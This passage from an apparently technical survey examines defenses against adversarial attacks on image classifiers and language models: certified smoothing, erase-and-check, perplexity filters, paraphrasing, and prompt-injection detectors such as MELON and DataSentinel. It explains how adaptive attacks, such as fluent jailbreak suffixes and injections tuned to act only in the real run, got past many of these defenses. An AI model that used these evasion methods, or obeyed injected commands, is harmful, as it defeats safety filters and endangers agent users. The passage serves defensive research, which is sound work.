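Getting an answer without a radius takes much less computation. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds per image, but the system abstained on 12% of ordinary images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can push the vote toward a tie. The system then often abstains, even though the change is within the certified radius.

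Recent work tries to improve this tradeoff. No single noise level works well at both small and large radii, so *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a second network to choose the level for each image. That choice must also withstand attack, because the theorem assumes the same noise level everywhere within the radius. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times as fast, using a linear approximation of the network near each image. Unlike a bound from counting votes, which is valid for any network, the resulting bound depends on the accuracy of that approximation.

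A different kind of certificate needs no sampling. If a network's output can change by at most K times the change in its input, then an output at distance m from the decision threshold can't cross it unless the input changes by at least m/K. Ordinary networks have a huge K, which makes this guarantee weak. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built networks of one to two billion parameters in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, so K is 1. At radius 1.0 on ImageNet, certified accuracy was up to 8 points higher than for earlier networks of this type. The guarantee is certain rather than 99.9% likely, but it requires a special architecture, while smoothing works with any classifier.

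### What the certificate leaves open

Beyond the radius, the theorem promises nothing. For a linear classifier, a successful attack exists just past it.

A Euclidean radius also translates poorly into other limits on an attack. Most of the image attacks described so far may change every pixel by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 4/255 on ImageNet. Changing every pixel by the full amount moves an image a Euclidean distance of about 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and 6.1 on ImageNet, well beyond the radii at which smoothing certifies most images. A slight rotation can move an image even further without changing what people see in it.

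A certified radius can also be too large. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for changes that stay within a certified limit but alter what an image shows. They tested a classifier of handwritten digits with a proven accuracy of 87% when every pixel may change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof used another method, but smoothing would have the same problem. An automated search produced 100 altered digits within that limit, and 40 people labeled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. The classifier gave the original label for 96% of the altered digits but agreed with the human labels on only 63%. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand, and the classifier agreed with people on 12% of those. Wherever the proof applied, the classifier had to keep the original label,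 even when people now saw a different digit.

The proof is correct, but it assumes the original label is right for every input in the allowed set. Choosing a better distance measure would solve this only if the measure always placed inputs with the same true label closer together than inputs with different ones. Tramèr and colleagues show that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task, since anyone with such a measure could classify an image by finding the nearest labeled example.

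For most photographs, certified radii are still well below this limit. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of length 19, while the largest radius in the table is 3.0. Small objects are more of a problem because a much shorter change can cover them.

### Erase-and-check

One can't add Gaussian noise to words, but smoothing doesn't require it, or even continuous data, as *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains. For jailbreaks, *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives a simpler argument that needs no randomness. Its method, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter, a model that labels prompts as harmful or safe. The system runs the filter on the full prompt and on every version made by removing between 1 and d tokens from the end. If the filter flags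 any version, the system rejects the prompt.

Let P be a harmful request and α a string of at most d tokens that the attacker adds at the end. At some point, the system erases exactly the tokens of α and runs the filter on P alone. Therefore

Pr[ system rejects P + α ] ≥ Pr[ filter flags P ]

whatever α is and however the attacker found it. The defender only has to measure the filter on plain harmful requests. A filter built on Llama 2 flagged 92% of 520 such requests, and a small classifier trained for the task, based on DistilBERT, flagged all 120 in its test set. The second result is less absolute than it sounds, since zero misses in 120 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2.5%, and the training requests came from the same collection.

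The system needs only one flag because attackers want harmful requests to look safe and have little reason to make safe requests look harmful. Kumar and colleagues show that a majority vote over the same versions could never certify a string longer than d/2, because every version that still contains part of the string might pass the filter. The stricter rule causes more false alarms, since each extra version is another chance for the filter to flag a harmless prompt. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, about 97% of safe prompts still passed with Llama 2 and 98% with the trained classifier.

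The number of versions to check depends on where the attacker may put the added tokens. For a 16-token request with 20 added tokens, the system has to check 21 versions if the added tokens are all at the end, about 530 if they form one block anywhere, and about 55 billion if they can be scattered. With scattered tokens, Kumar and colleagues' faster filter took 0.32 seconds per prompt to cover two added tokens and 28 seconds to cover six.

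Kumar and colleagues also tried checking only a random 30% of the shortened versions. This detected more than 90% of attacks with 20-token suffixes, but it again relies on attacks being fragile. The sample contains the plain request only 30% of the time, so most of the detections must have come from versions where part of the suffix remained but no longer worked. Those suffixes had been optimized against the filter alone. An attacker who knew about the erasures could look for a suffix that still works when shortened, and only the full procedure has a guarantee against that.

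### Reworded requests

Even the full guarantee assumes that the attacker only adds to the original request. If the attacker paraphrases the request or wraps it in a fictional scenario, removing tokens may never leave anything the filter recognizes. The inequality still holds, but P is now the reworded request, and the filter may be poor at flagging such requests.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested this on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, using 100 publicly circulating jailbreak prompts that were written in fluent language and not adapted to the defense. The success rate stayed exactly the same however many tokens erase-and-check removed.

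SmoothLLM's certificate also covers only added suffixes, and it holds only if those suffixes are k-unstable. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* weakens this assumption but does not remove it. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does not assume that attacks are fragile, and it lets the attacker change a limited number of tokens anywhere in the user's text. The defense makes many copies of the prompt, randomly hides most of the user's N tokens in each so that only k stay visible, and takes a vote over the copies on whether the model should refuse. Cheng, Yang and colleagues also fine-tune the model on partly hidden prompts, for the same reason that image classifiers need training on noise.

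If the attacker changes r tokens, a copy contains none of them with probability

P₀ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The attack can't affect those copies, so it can change at most a share 1 − P₀ of the votes. Each changed vote can take one from the winner and give one to the runner-up, so the outcome is safe if

p_A − p_B > 2(1 − P₀)

Cheng and colleagues' algorithm uses a weaker condition, p_A − p_B > 1 − 2P₀, which is not sufficient. Suppose a prompt has four tokens, each copy shows one of them, and three of the four lead to a refusal. For two changed tokens, P₀ is one half, and the condition certifies the refusal because p_A − p_B is 0.5 and 1 − 2P₀ is 0. But an attacker who replaces two of the three tokens that lead to a refusal can cut the share of refusals to 25%.

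The correct condition is hard to meet. If an attacker can change 20 tokens in a 120-token prompt, even a unanimous vote can be certified only when each copy shows at most three tokens, which is rarely enough to tell what the user is asking. Cheng and colleagues report that their system cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama-3 from 84.2% to 1.2%, but the certificate does not guarantee that result for attacks they didn't test.

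## Detecting attacks by how they react to a disturbance

A defender who can't undo an attack may still be able to detect it and refuse to answer. Some detectors change the input, or the context around it, and check how the system's output changes. If attacks are fragile, the change in output should reveal them. Detection looks easier than purification because the defender doesn't have to recover the right answer.

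*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten early detectors for attacked images and bypassed them all. It showed that adversarial examples need not have the properties that the detectors' designers had thought intrinsic to them.

A detector's detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs it flags. Picking 5% of all inputs at random would flag 5% of attacks and 5% of ordinary inputs, so a detector is useful only if its detection rate is higher than its false positive rate.

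### Class scores under noise

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, assume that common attacks overfit to one exact image and are not robust to noise. In their tests, noise made the true class more probable, but generally not enough to make it the predicted class. They therefore look for smaller shifts in the scores that a network computes for each class, rather than relying on noise to restore the right label.

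Let zᵢ(x) be the score of class i and y the class that the network predicts. The lead of class i over the predicted class is

Δᵢ(x) = zᵢ(x) − z_y(x)

which is negative for every other class. The test measures how much that lead changes, on average, under random noise η:

Dᵢ(x) = E[ Δᵢ(x + η) ] − Δᵢ(x)

If some class gains on the predicted class by more than a threshold, the detector flags the image, and the class that gained is probably the true one. Roth and colleagues standardized D for each pair of classes and set the thresholds so that the detector flags about 1% of ordinary images.

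In a linear classifier, zero-mean noise does not change any lead on average, so D is zero for every input, attacked or not. The test therefore responds to curvature. It catches images at a sharp peak, where the predicted class's lead shrinks in most directions. Attacked images were on average slightly farther from the nearest boundary than ordinary ones (0.37 against 0.27), so distance to the boundary would not have separated the two groups in the expected way.

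The test detected 99.1% of standard PGD attacks on the largest CIFAR-10 network, with 0.2% false positives. When Roth and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that used EOT with 100 noise draws per step, detection fell to 71.4% and false positives rose to 4.5%. They considered that detection rate remarkably high against an attacker who knew about the defense.

Tramèr and colleagues, in their 2020 study of thirteen defenses, found out why that attack had done so poorly. They split the statistic into two parts:

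Dᵢ(x) = E[ zᵢ(x + η) − z_y(x + η) ] + [ z_y(x) − zᵢ(x) ]

The first part is high when noise often favors another class, and the second is high when the network is very confident in its original answer. An attack that stops just past the boundary has a normal second part but an abnormal first. PGD keeps raising the wrong class's score, so its second part is abnormal. Adding EOT to PGD makes the first part normal but not the second, so the detector flags the image because the network is too confident.

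The attacker therefore needs an image with ordinary stability and ordinary confidence. Tramèr and colleagues took an unaltered image x_t from another class and searched for a small change that would reproduce its scores, minimizing

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the attacks. A version of the detector that used ten sources of noise and more compute caught 10%. Averaging this objective over noise as well reduced detection to 0%. Roth and colleagues had also used EOT, but with an objective that rewarded excess confidence.

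Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently found much the same attack. They made attack images whose scores matched the average scores of ordinary images, both with and without noise. The test detected at most 2.2% of these attack images at a 5% false positive rate. They were nearly as robust to noise as ordinary images, although no pixel had changed by more than 8/255. Attackers could therefore avoid the fragility that the test relied on without being allowed any more distortion.

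They then tried to repair the detector by training a small neural network to recognize the new attacks. It caught 62.7% of them, but only 1.7% once the attacker also targeted the network. After repeated rounds of attack and retraining, the detector caught 2.9%, still below its 5% false positive rate. This process adversarially trained only the detector and left the classifier unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues note that scores are harder to match when the classifier is adversarially trained, so the test might work better on such a classifier.

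### Two tests meant to conflict

A second detector tries to prevent this by adding a test that stable attacks should fail. In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) observed that random noise rarely changes an ordinary image's label, but a gradient-based attack can change it in a few steps. The detector tests for both properties. A minimal attack fails the first test because it is unstable under noise. An attack optimized to withstand noise moves the image deep into the wrong class, so it should fail the second test because a further attack would need many steps to change the label again.

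The detector adds Gaussian noise to the image and measures how much the classifier's probabilities change. It then attacks the image and counts the steps until the label changes. It rejects the image if either number is too high. Yu and colleagues tested it with an adaptive attack whose objective had four terms: one to fool the classifier, one to stay stable under noise, and two to stay within a step or so of the decision boundary. The table gives detection rates on ImageNet for one version of this attack at three step sizes, with a 20% false positive rate.

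| Attacker's step size | Noise test alone | Step-count test alone | Both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.10 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

As the attack got better at passing one test, it got worse at passing the other. Yu and colleagues concluded that the two criteria were mutually exclusive for an attacker, though they did not suggest that the detector was impervious. In the worst case it caught 49% of attacks, far more than the roughly 0% caught by an earlier detector in the same setting, but rejecting a fifth of ordinary images is a serious drawback.

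They call it almost paradoxical that ordinary images pass both tests, but the same thing happens with the toy linear classifier. An image 2.33s from the boundary keeps its label in 99% of noisy copies, even though that distance is very small compared with the length of the noise. An attacker who may move the image twice its distance to the boundary can move it straight across to its mirror point, 2.33s away on the other side. The moved image is as stable as the original and as close to the boundary, so it passes both tests too.

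Tramèr and colleagues found such points in the real networks. They first ran PGD to get an attack image x′ deep in the wrong class, then looked along the straight line back to the original x:

x_α = α · x′ + (1 − α) · x

If a point on the line was stable but too far from the boundary, they moved closer to x. If it was close enough but unstable, they moved back toward x′. If it failed both tests, they started again from a new x′. This reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, with no attack detected on either dataset. The stretch of the line that passed both tests was sometimes so short that checking 1,000 points along the line missed it.

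The trade-off in the table therefore came from a limitation of the four-term search. Each gradient step has to balance all four terms, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the first term had outweighed the others. They also found that the attack code did not normalize the gradient, although standard PGD does for this kind of perturbation limit. The gradient can be 100,000 times smaller when a classifier is confident than when it is undecided, so without normalization the attack hardly changes the input.

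The detector's own step counter had the same flaw. It was supposed to measure distance to the boundary, but confidence strongly affected the count. Tramèr and colleagues think a corrected version would probably have done better, but they did not test one. The ImageNet attacks could also change each pixel by up to 0.1, more than six times the usual 4/255, which leaves plenty of room to reach a mirror point. Their result shows that the published detector fails under its own threat model, but a corrected one might hold up better under a tighter limit.

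### Thirteen defenses and their adaptive tests

Designers had already tested nearly all of the thirteen defenses in the study, including both detectors, against adaptive attacks of their own. Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that leading conferences had accepted and that each illustrated a different idea, and they reported on every one they chose. For each defense, they read the paper and code, wrote down why the original evaluation might have missed something, and tested those guesses under the designers' own threat model. They started with plain gradient descent and made the attack more complex only when that failed. Designers of twelve of the thirteen defenses replied and confirmed the results.

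Their attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried. The usual problem with the designers' attacks was the objective. A good objective is consistent, meaning that a higher value always gives a stronger attack. Confidence is not a consistent objective for PGD against the test of Roth and colleagues, because raising it past a certain point makes detection more likely.

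The same problem appeared in a defense that Tramèr and colleagues had expected to hold up. It adversarially trains one detector per class and rejects an image if the detector for the predicted class doesn't accept it. The designers' attack tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong classes at once, when it only had to fool one. Targeting one class at a time cut accuracy under attack from 30% to 11% for one version and from 55% to 37% for another, with 5% false positives. More steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more point, so these figures are probably close to the defense's true accuracy under attack. Like the adversarially trained classifiers that survived earlier tests, this detector kept some of its robustness, although the better version did worse than ordinary adversarial training.

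Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automated tool can replace an attack designed for the specific defense. AutoAttack, for example, can't be applied directly to many of these defenses, including the detectors.

### Replacing the user's request

For language-model agents, the premise is reversed, and too much stability is the sign of an attack. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for instance by reading files or sending emails. If the agent obeys a command injected into a web page, that command determines its next action instead of the user's request. Replacing the request should therefore not change the action.

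*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector built on this idea. At each step, it runs the agent twice on the same tool outputs, once with the user's real request and once with a neutral substitute, such as a request to summarize the material. If a tool call in the real run closely resembles any call the substitute run has made so far, MELON stops the agent before it acts. It keeps earlier calls for comparison because the substitute run has no other work to do and often reaches the injected task sooner.

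MELON compares only the tool calls and ignores the text around them, which varies more. Comparing complete responses would have let through 17.3% of attempts using the strongest attack tested, instead of 0.95%. MELON also doesn't flag an attack based on the substitute run alone, because many injections fail in the real run and stopping the agent for those would interrupt harmless work.

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with 629 combinations of user task and injected task. They used four fixed styles of injection. On GPT-4o, a 2024 model, MELON reduced the average attack success rate from 16.1% to 0.24%. With MELON, the rate on Llama-3.3-70B was 1.3%. MELON's second run doubles the number of model calls, and when there was no attack, the share of tasks completed on GPT-4o fell from 80% to 68%.

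The false positive rate was 9.28%, or nine of the 97 user tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues consider these real security risks. The premise also fails on these ordinary inputs, because the user asked for an action that depends on the retrieved text.

Of 66 attacks that MELON missed, 73% succeeded through the agent's text, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. These attacks make no tool call for MELON to compare.

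The paper also offers a guarantee for a version with n different substitute requests. Suppose each comparison gives a similarity between 0 and 1, the comparisons are independent, and for attacks their expected value μ is above the alarm threshold θ. The chance of missing an attack is then at most

exp( −2n(μ − θ)² )

With n = 100, μ = 0.7 and θ = 0.5, this bound is about 0.03%. But it assumes that μ exceeds θ, meaning that injected commands keep acting when the request changes. If an attacker lowers μ to 0.3, the same inequality limits the chance of catching the attack to 0.03%, and adding more substitute requests makes detection even less likely. Majority voting had the same problem with an attack image already across a flat boundary.

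An attacker can lower μ. In their October 2025 study of twelve defenses, Nasr and colleagues used a search in which a language model proposes changes to the injected text and the search keeps the most successful versions. Without knowledge of how MELON works, the search reached a 76% success rate on Llama-3.3-70B because it happened to find injections that took effect only in the real run. With full knowledge of the defense, it reached 95%. Tests with the four fixed styles of injection had shown almost nothing about how hard it would be to find injections that take effect only in the real run.

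### Checking for a hidden key

DataSentinel tests retrieved text before the main model uses it. It gives the text to a separate detector model, along with an instruction to repeat a random key and ignore everything else. If the key is missing from the reply, the text has presumably diverted the detector model, so the system flags the text. This general method is called known-answer detection.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, improved on it by making the detector model deliberately easier to divert. A gullible model should react even to injections that are only just strong enough to work on the main model. To prepare for adaptive attacks, they trained it in the manner of adversarial training. The simulated attacker looks for text x that minimizes

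ℓ(k, g(x)) + α · ℓ(t, f(x))

where g(x) is the detector model's reply, k the key, f(x) the main model's reply, t the attacker's desired output, and ℓ a measure of how far a reply is from its target. Training then pushes the detector model to drop the key on such text and to repeat it on clean text.

Across seven kinds of task, such as spam detection and summarization, DataSentinel flagged at most about 1% of clean texts and missed at most 7% of existing attacks. Liu and colleagues also tried an adaptive attacker who knew everything except the key and optimized over randomly drawn keys, which is EOT with keys in place of rotations. DataSentinel still missed at most 6% of these adaptive attacks, except when the user's task and the injected task were both sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative), where it missed 87%. In that case the attacker only needs to make the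 model answer the user's own question wrongly, as with an adversarial image, and doesn't need to inject an instruction.

Nasr and colleagues used two tasks, sentiment analysis and spam detection, and tested each as the attacker's replacement for the other. They trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write the injected text, rewarding it when the main model performed the attacker's task. They bypassed DataSentinel in every case, and the main model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as without a defense. The two tasks differed, so the 87% exception can't explain this result.

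A more likely explanation is that the attack used during training was weak. Liu and colleagues' simulated attacker ran ten steps of GCG in each of three rounds and could change only a short string between the clean text and the injected prompt. The adaptive attack in their tests ran for 50 steps, a tenth of the number in the original GCG attack. A formal analysis, *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025), also found that known-answer detection itself has a structural weakness that an attacker can exploit without access to the model's weights.

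Keeping the key secret protected very little, because an attacker can pass the test without knowing the key. The detector model will supply it if the text lets the model follow its instructions.

### Whether the conditions really conflict

In all four cases, the attacker searched for an input that both produced the harmful result and passed the detector's test. The designers had measured attacks that ignored the test or made a poor attempt to pass it, so they couldn't conclude from those measurements whether any input could do both.

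For images, a combined search often fails because progress on one condition undoes progress on the other. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, get around this by working on one condition at a time. If a is the gradient for fooling the classifier and b the gradient for fooling the detector, the attacker can remove from a the part that lies along b:

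a − (a · b / ‖b‖²) · b

A small step in the remaining direction helps fool the classifier and, to a first approximation, leaves the detector's output unchanged. Such a direction exists unless the two gradients lie along exactly the same line, which is unlikely when the attacker can change thousands of pixels. The method reduced four detection defenses to 0% accuracy, with 0% of the attacks detected.

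A detector whose test no attack could pass while still causing a misclassification would be a remarkable achievement, because Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that it could be turned into a robust classifier. Suppose that a system passes ordinary images and labels them correctly, and that it either flags or correctly labels every image within distance ε of them. Given an attacked image within ε/2 of its original, one can search all images within ε/2 of the attacked image for one that the detector passes. At least one exists, because the original passes. Any image that passes is within ε of the original, so its label must be right. The search therefore yields a classifier that is robust up to ε/2.

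A robust classifier built from a detector would take far too long to run, but the construction offers a way to check claims about detectors. Of 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 had reported results implying a classifier far more robust than any known at the time.

That proof assumes a limit on how far the attacker can change the input, and injected text usually has no such limit. For agents, the conflict arises only if text can't have one effect in the real run and another in the check. Language models are supposed to respond differently to the same document when the request changes, so there is little reason to expect a conflict. Making the detector model more susceptible to injected text may help the attacker, because the detector then behaves less like the main model.

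Newer designs add more comparisons. *AttriGuard* (2026) compares an agent's proposed action with those of "shadow" runs and allows it if any shadow run did something similar. This reverses MELON's rule, so an attacker would want the injection to work in a shadow run as well. A language model judges the similarity and may also allow an action that seems a sensible step toward the user's goal, which gives the attacker a second way to get a malicious action allowed.

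*AgentSentry* (2026) replays a step in up to four versions, with the user's request intact or masked and the tool output raw or sanitized. An injection that works only with the real request, like those that beat MELON, would have no effect in the masked runs. But AgentSentry could still detect it if the action it causes disappeared when the tool output was sanitized with the request intact. To avoid that, the attacker needs an injection that survives the sanitizer. Like an image purifier, the sanitizer has to remove the attack while keeping the information that the user's task requires.

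## Spelling, paraphrase and perplexity: is optimized text easier to disrupt?

Defenses that rely on fragility looked more promising for text than for images, because searching over discrete tokens with only rough guidance from gradients takes a lot of computation. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, estimated that attacks like GCG need five to six orders of magnitude more computation than image attacks. The resulting strings also tend to look like nonsense, so a defender might detect them, or destroy them by rewording the prompt in a way that preserves the meaning of ordinary requests.

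### Correcting and rewriting text for classifiers

Researchers tried these ideas on text classifiers before chatbots were common. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) describes a model trained to read a sentence that may contain misspellings and predict the intended words. A separate classifier then uses only those predictions to label film reviews as positive or negative. The paper tested a classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model from 2018. Without the defense, one well-chosen character edit per review cut its accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. Word recognition raised it to 75%.

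The attacker in this test tried every allowed edit until one changed the label, so a weak search can't explain the result. But the attacker could not change the first or last letter of a word, or edit short or very common words. Pruthi and colleagues chose these limits because people can still read words whose inner letters are scrambled.

They also found that a more accurate word recognizer does not always give a more robust classifier. What also matters is how many different inputs the attacker can still produce, which they call sensitivity:

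sensitivity = E[ number of distinct outputs / number of allowed misspellings ]

where the average is over sentences. If 200 misspellings of a sentence lead to only four different outputs, its sensitivity is 0.02, and the attacker has four inputs to try instead of 200. A recognizer can lower its sensitivity by replacing every word it doesn't know with the same neutral word, but it then gets more words wrong.

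Five years later, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues dropped the limits on which characters the attacker could change (*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, 2024). Their attack, Charmer, can insert, delete or replace any character, up to ten per review. It succeeded every time against word recognition, with an average of 1.3 edits, and every time against a second defense, which gives similar words a shared code. Under the defenders' limits, the same attack succeeded 70% of the time against word recognition and 1% of the time against the second defense.

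Lifting a single limit was often enough for the attack to succeed. Success rates rose to 99% and 98% when the attacker could use characters other than lowercase letters, and to 99% and 89% when the attacker could change the first letter of a word. The second defense's near-perfect record therefore depended on limits that a spammer has no reason to follow.

Adversarial training helped only against the kind of edit used in training. Training on attacks that replace whole tokens cut their success rate from 95% to 71%. Single-character edits succeeded 67% of the time against the same classifier, compared with 64% against an ordinary one. Training on Charmer's single-character edits cut their success rate from 64% to 20%, but it also lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 92.4% to 87.2% and did not make token replacement less successful.

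Other defenses make several randomly changed copies of the text and take a vote among the model's predictions, much like the region vote for images. SAFER replaces words with random synonyms, and SampleShielder deletes random parts of the text. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023) compares both with ATINTER, a language model trained to undo attacks and leave unaltered text alone. ATINTER was trained on the output of TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for near-synonyms, including the intermediate steps of each attack. The table shows accuracy on ordinary text and the share of TextFooler attacks that failed.

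| Defense | Reviews: accuracy | Reviews: failed attacks | News: accuracy | News: failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 4.8% | 94.9% | 18.2% |
| Random synonyms (SAFER) | 89.3% | 8.7% | 91.2% | 15.7% |
| Random deletion (SampleShielder) | 76.8% | 6.6% | 90.8% | 52.6% |
| Learned rewriting (ATINTER) | 92.0% | 24.0% | 94.7% | 73.0% |

Random deletion works fairly well on news stories, which average 44 words and usually keep their topic when some words are missing. The reviews average nine words, and deleting one word can reverse the verdict. On a third task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, random deletion cut accuracy on ordinary text from 83.5% to 41.4%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

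ATINTER hardly affects ordinary text, but the attack it was trained on still succeeded on reviews three quarters of the time. Averaged over five attacks, ATINTER raised the attacks' failure rate on reviews from 20% to 29%, and a rewriter about 14 times as large raised it to 46%. These are probably upper bounds, because Gupta and colleagues did not test an attack aimed at the rewriter. They expected such an attack to be difficult because the attacker sees the classifier's scores but not the rewriter's.

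### Perplexity filters

Jailbreaks gave defenders an additional clue, because GCG's suffixes look so unlike normal writing. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens x₁, …, xₙ, it is

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

where P is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. Suppose a model gives the five words of "The dog chased the ball" probabilities of 0.2, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. Their product is 0.0001, and the perplexity is 0.0001 to the power −1/5, or about 6.3. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about six equally likely words. If the last word is "parliament" instead, with a probability of 0.000002, the perplexity rises to 63.

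One odd word raises the perplexity of a longer text much less. The same substitution in a 50-word passage would raise it by only 26%. Some filters therefore compute the perplexity of each short stretch, or window, and flag the prompt if any window's perplexity exceeds a threshold.

Jain and colleagues tested both kinds of filter on GCG attacks against five open models with about seven billion parameters each. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a standard collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so that none of those requests would trigger the filter. The whole-prompt filter let through at most 1% of the attacks, and the ten-token-window filter let through none.

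They then gave the attacker a reason to write more fluently, by minimizing

(1 − α) · L_target + α · L_ppl

where the first loss is low when the model starts to comply, the second is low when the suffix has low perplexity, and α sets the balance. At α = 0.1, nearly all attacks passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. With more weight on fluency, the attack became ineffective. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to ten helped the attacker. These attacks succeeded 52% of the time without a filter, and 32% of them passed the windowed filter. If the two outcomes were independent, about one attempt in six would achieve both.

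The filters also wrongly flagged normal instructions, an average of 6.3% for the whole-prompt filter and 8.9% for the windowed filter, with rates for individual models ranging from 2.5% to 16%. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, a filter with the 8.9% rate would block about 89 ordinary prompts for every attack it caught. Jain and colleagues called such losses untenable and suggested passing flagged prompts to another defense instead of rejecting them.

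### Paraphrasing and retokenization

One such defense is to have another language model reword the prompt. Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for this. They also tried retokenization, which randomly splits tokens into smaller pieces, such as "studying" into "study" and "ing", so the model receives the same text as a different sequence of tokens. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded. Its retokenization results come from skipping 40% of the steps that normally merge pieces into larger tokens.

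| Model | No suffix | GCG suffix | GCG, then paraphrase | GCG, then retokenization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% | 52% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% | 52% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect on both models. It does not appear to have reduced compliance any further, since Guanaco still answered a third of the harmful requests, as it had without any attack. Alpaca-7B complied with 95% of plain harmful requests, and the attack still succeeded 88% of the time after paraphrasing. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by about 10% on two of the models and 15% on Guanaco.

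Retokenization was a weaker defense, and it raised the success rate of plain harmful requests on Vicuna from 6% to 11%. Safety training apparently works less well on text split in unusual ways, so a defense that disrupts an attack can also weaken the model's refusals.

Neither retokenization nor paraphrasing faced a thorough adaptive attack. Against retokenization, Jain and colleagues tried strings of single characters, which splitting should not affect, but these did no better than the original attack. They did not optimize over many random splits, as EOT would. Against paraphrasing, they showed that an optimized input could make a paraphraser reproduce a ten-token attack string exactly. This required access to the paraphraser's weights, which an outsider would not normally have.

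They argued more broadly that simple defenses might last longer for text than they had for images. An image attacker can usually satisfy several objectives at once, but GCG failed to satisfy even two. They also thought attackers would rarely have full access to commercial systems, and that a defense is worth having if it makes attacks much harder. They were cautious about how long this would last, writing that the weakness of text optimizers "may rapidly change in the future. Or it may not."

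The argument is reasonable, but it applies to only one family of search methods. When a search fails to find an input that meets two goals, that is weak evidence that none exists, as with the image detectors whose tests supposedly conflicted. An attacker can also start with fluent text and never produce nonsense.

### Rewrites that keep the meaning

*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes a defense designed with fluent attacks in mind. Random character changes can make an ordinary prompt hard to understand, so the defense uses seven kinds of rewrite instead: correcting the spelling, changing verbs to the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarizing, paraphrasing and reformatting. The system makes several rewritten copies of the prompt and gets a reply to each. A judge model labels each reply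 as a refusal or an answer, and the system returns a randomly chosen reply from the majority.

Mild rewrites are best for ordinary prompts and drastic ones for attacks, so Ji and colleagues trained a small network to choose the type of rewrite for each prompt. It learned to favor summarizing and reformatting for jailbreaks, and spelling and tense changes for ordinary instructions.

They tested the system against GCG and against PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request in fluent prose until another model complies. The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna-13B for 50 harmful requests. The static attacks had all worked on the undefended model, while the adaptive ones ran directly against the defended system. The last column gives the share of explicit instructions, such as "use only lowercase letters", that the model followed on ordinary prompts.

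| Defense | Static GCG | Static PAIR | Adaptive PAIR | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 76% | 46.8% |
| One paraphrase | 20% | 36% | 70% | 29.8% |
| Several summaries and a vote | 4% | 28% | 38% | 29.1% |
| Chosen rewrites and a vote | 2% | 20% | 34% | 44.2% |

A single paraphrase seems to stop nearly two thirds of static PAIR attacks. When PAIR ran on the defended system, paraphrasing lowered its success rate only from 76% to 70%, a difference of three requests. The full method more than halved the success rate with little loss of performance on ordinary prompts, but a third of the requests still succeeded. PAIR works only from the system's replies, so a stronger attacker might look for prompts that steer the network toward mild rewrites. Ji and colleagues did not report an adaptive version of GCG.

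Gao and colleagues' argument about image transformations applies here. If a rewrite preserves every prompt's meaning and the model responds to meaning, an attack that works through its meaning will still work. Summarizing helps because it loses some content, which can include the fictional story around a harmful request. But it also drops details that ordinary users care about, and the share of instructions followed fell from 46.8% to 29.1%.

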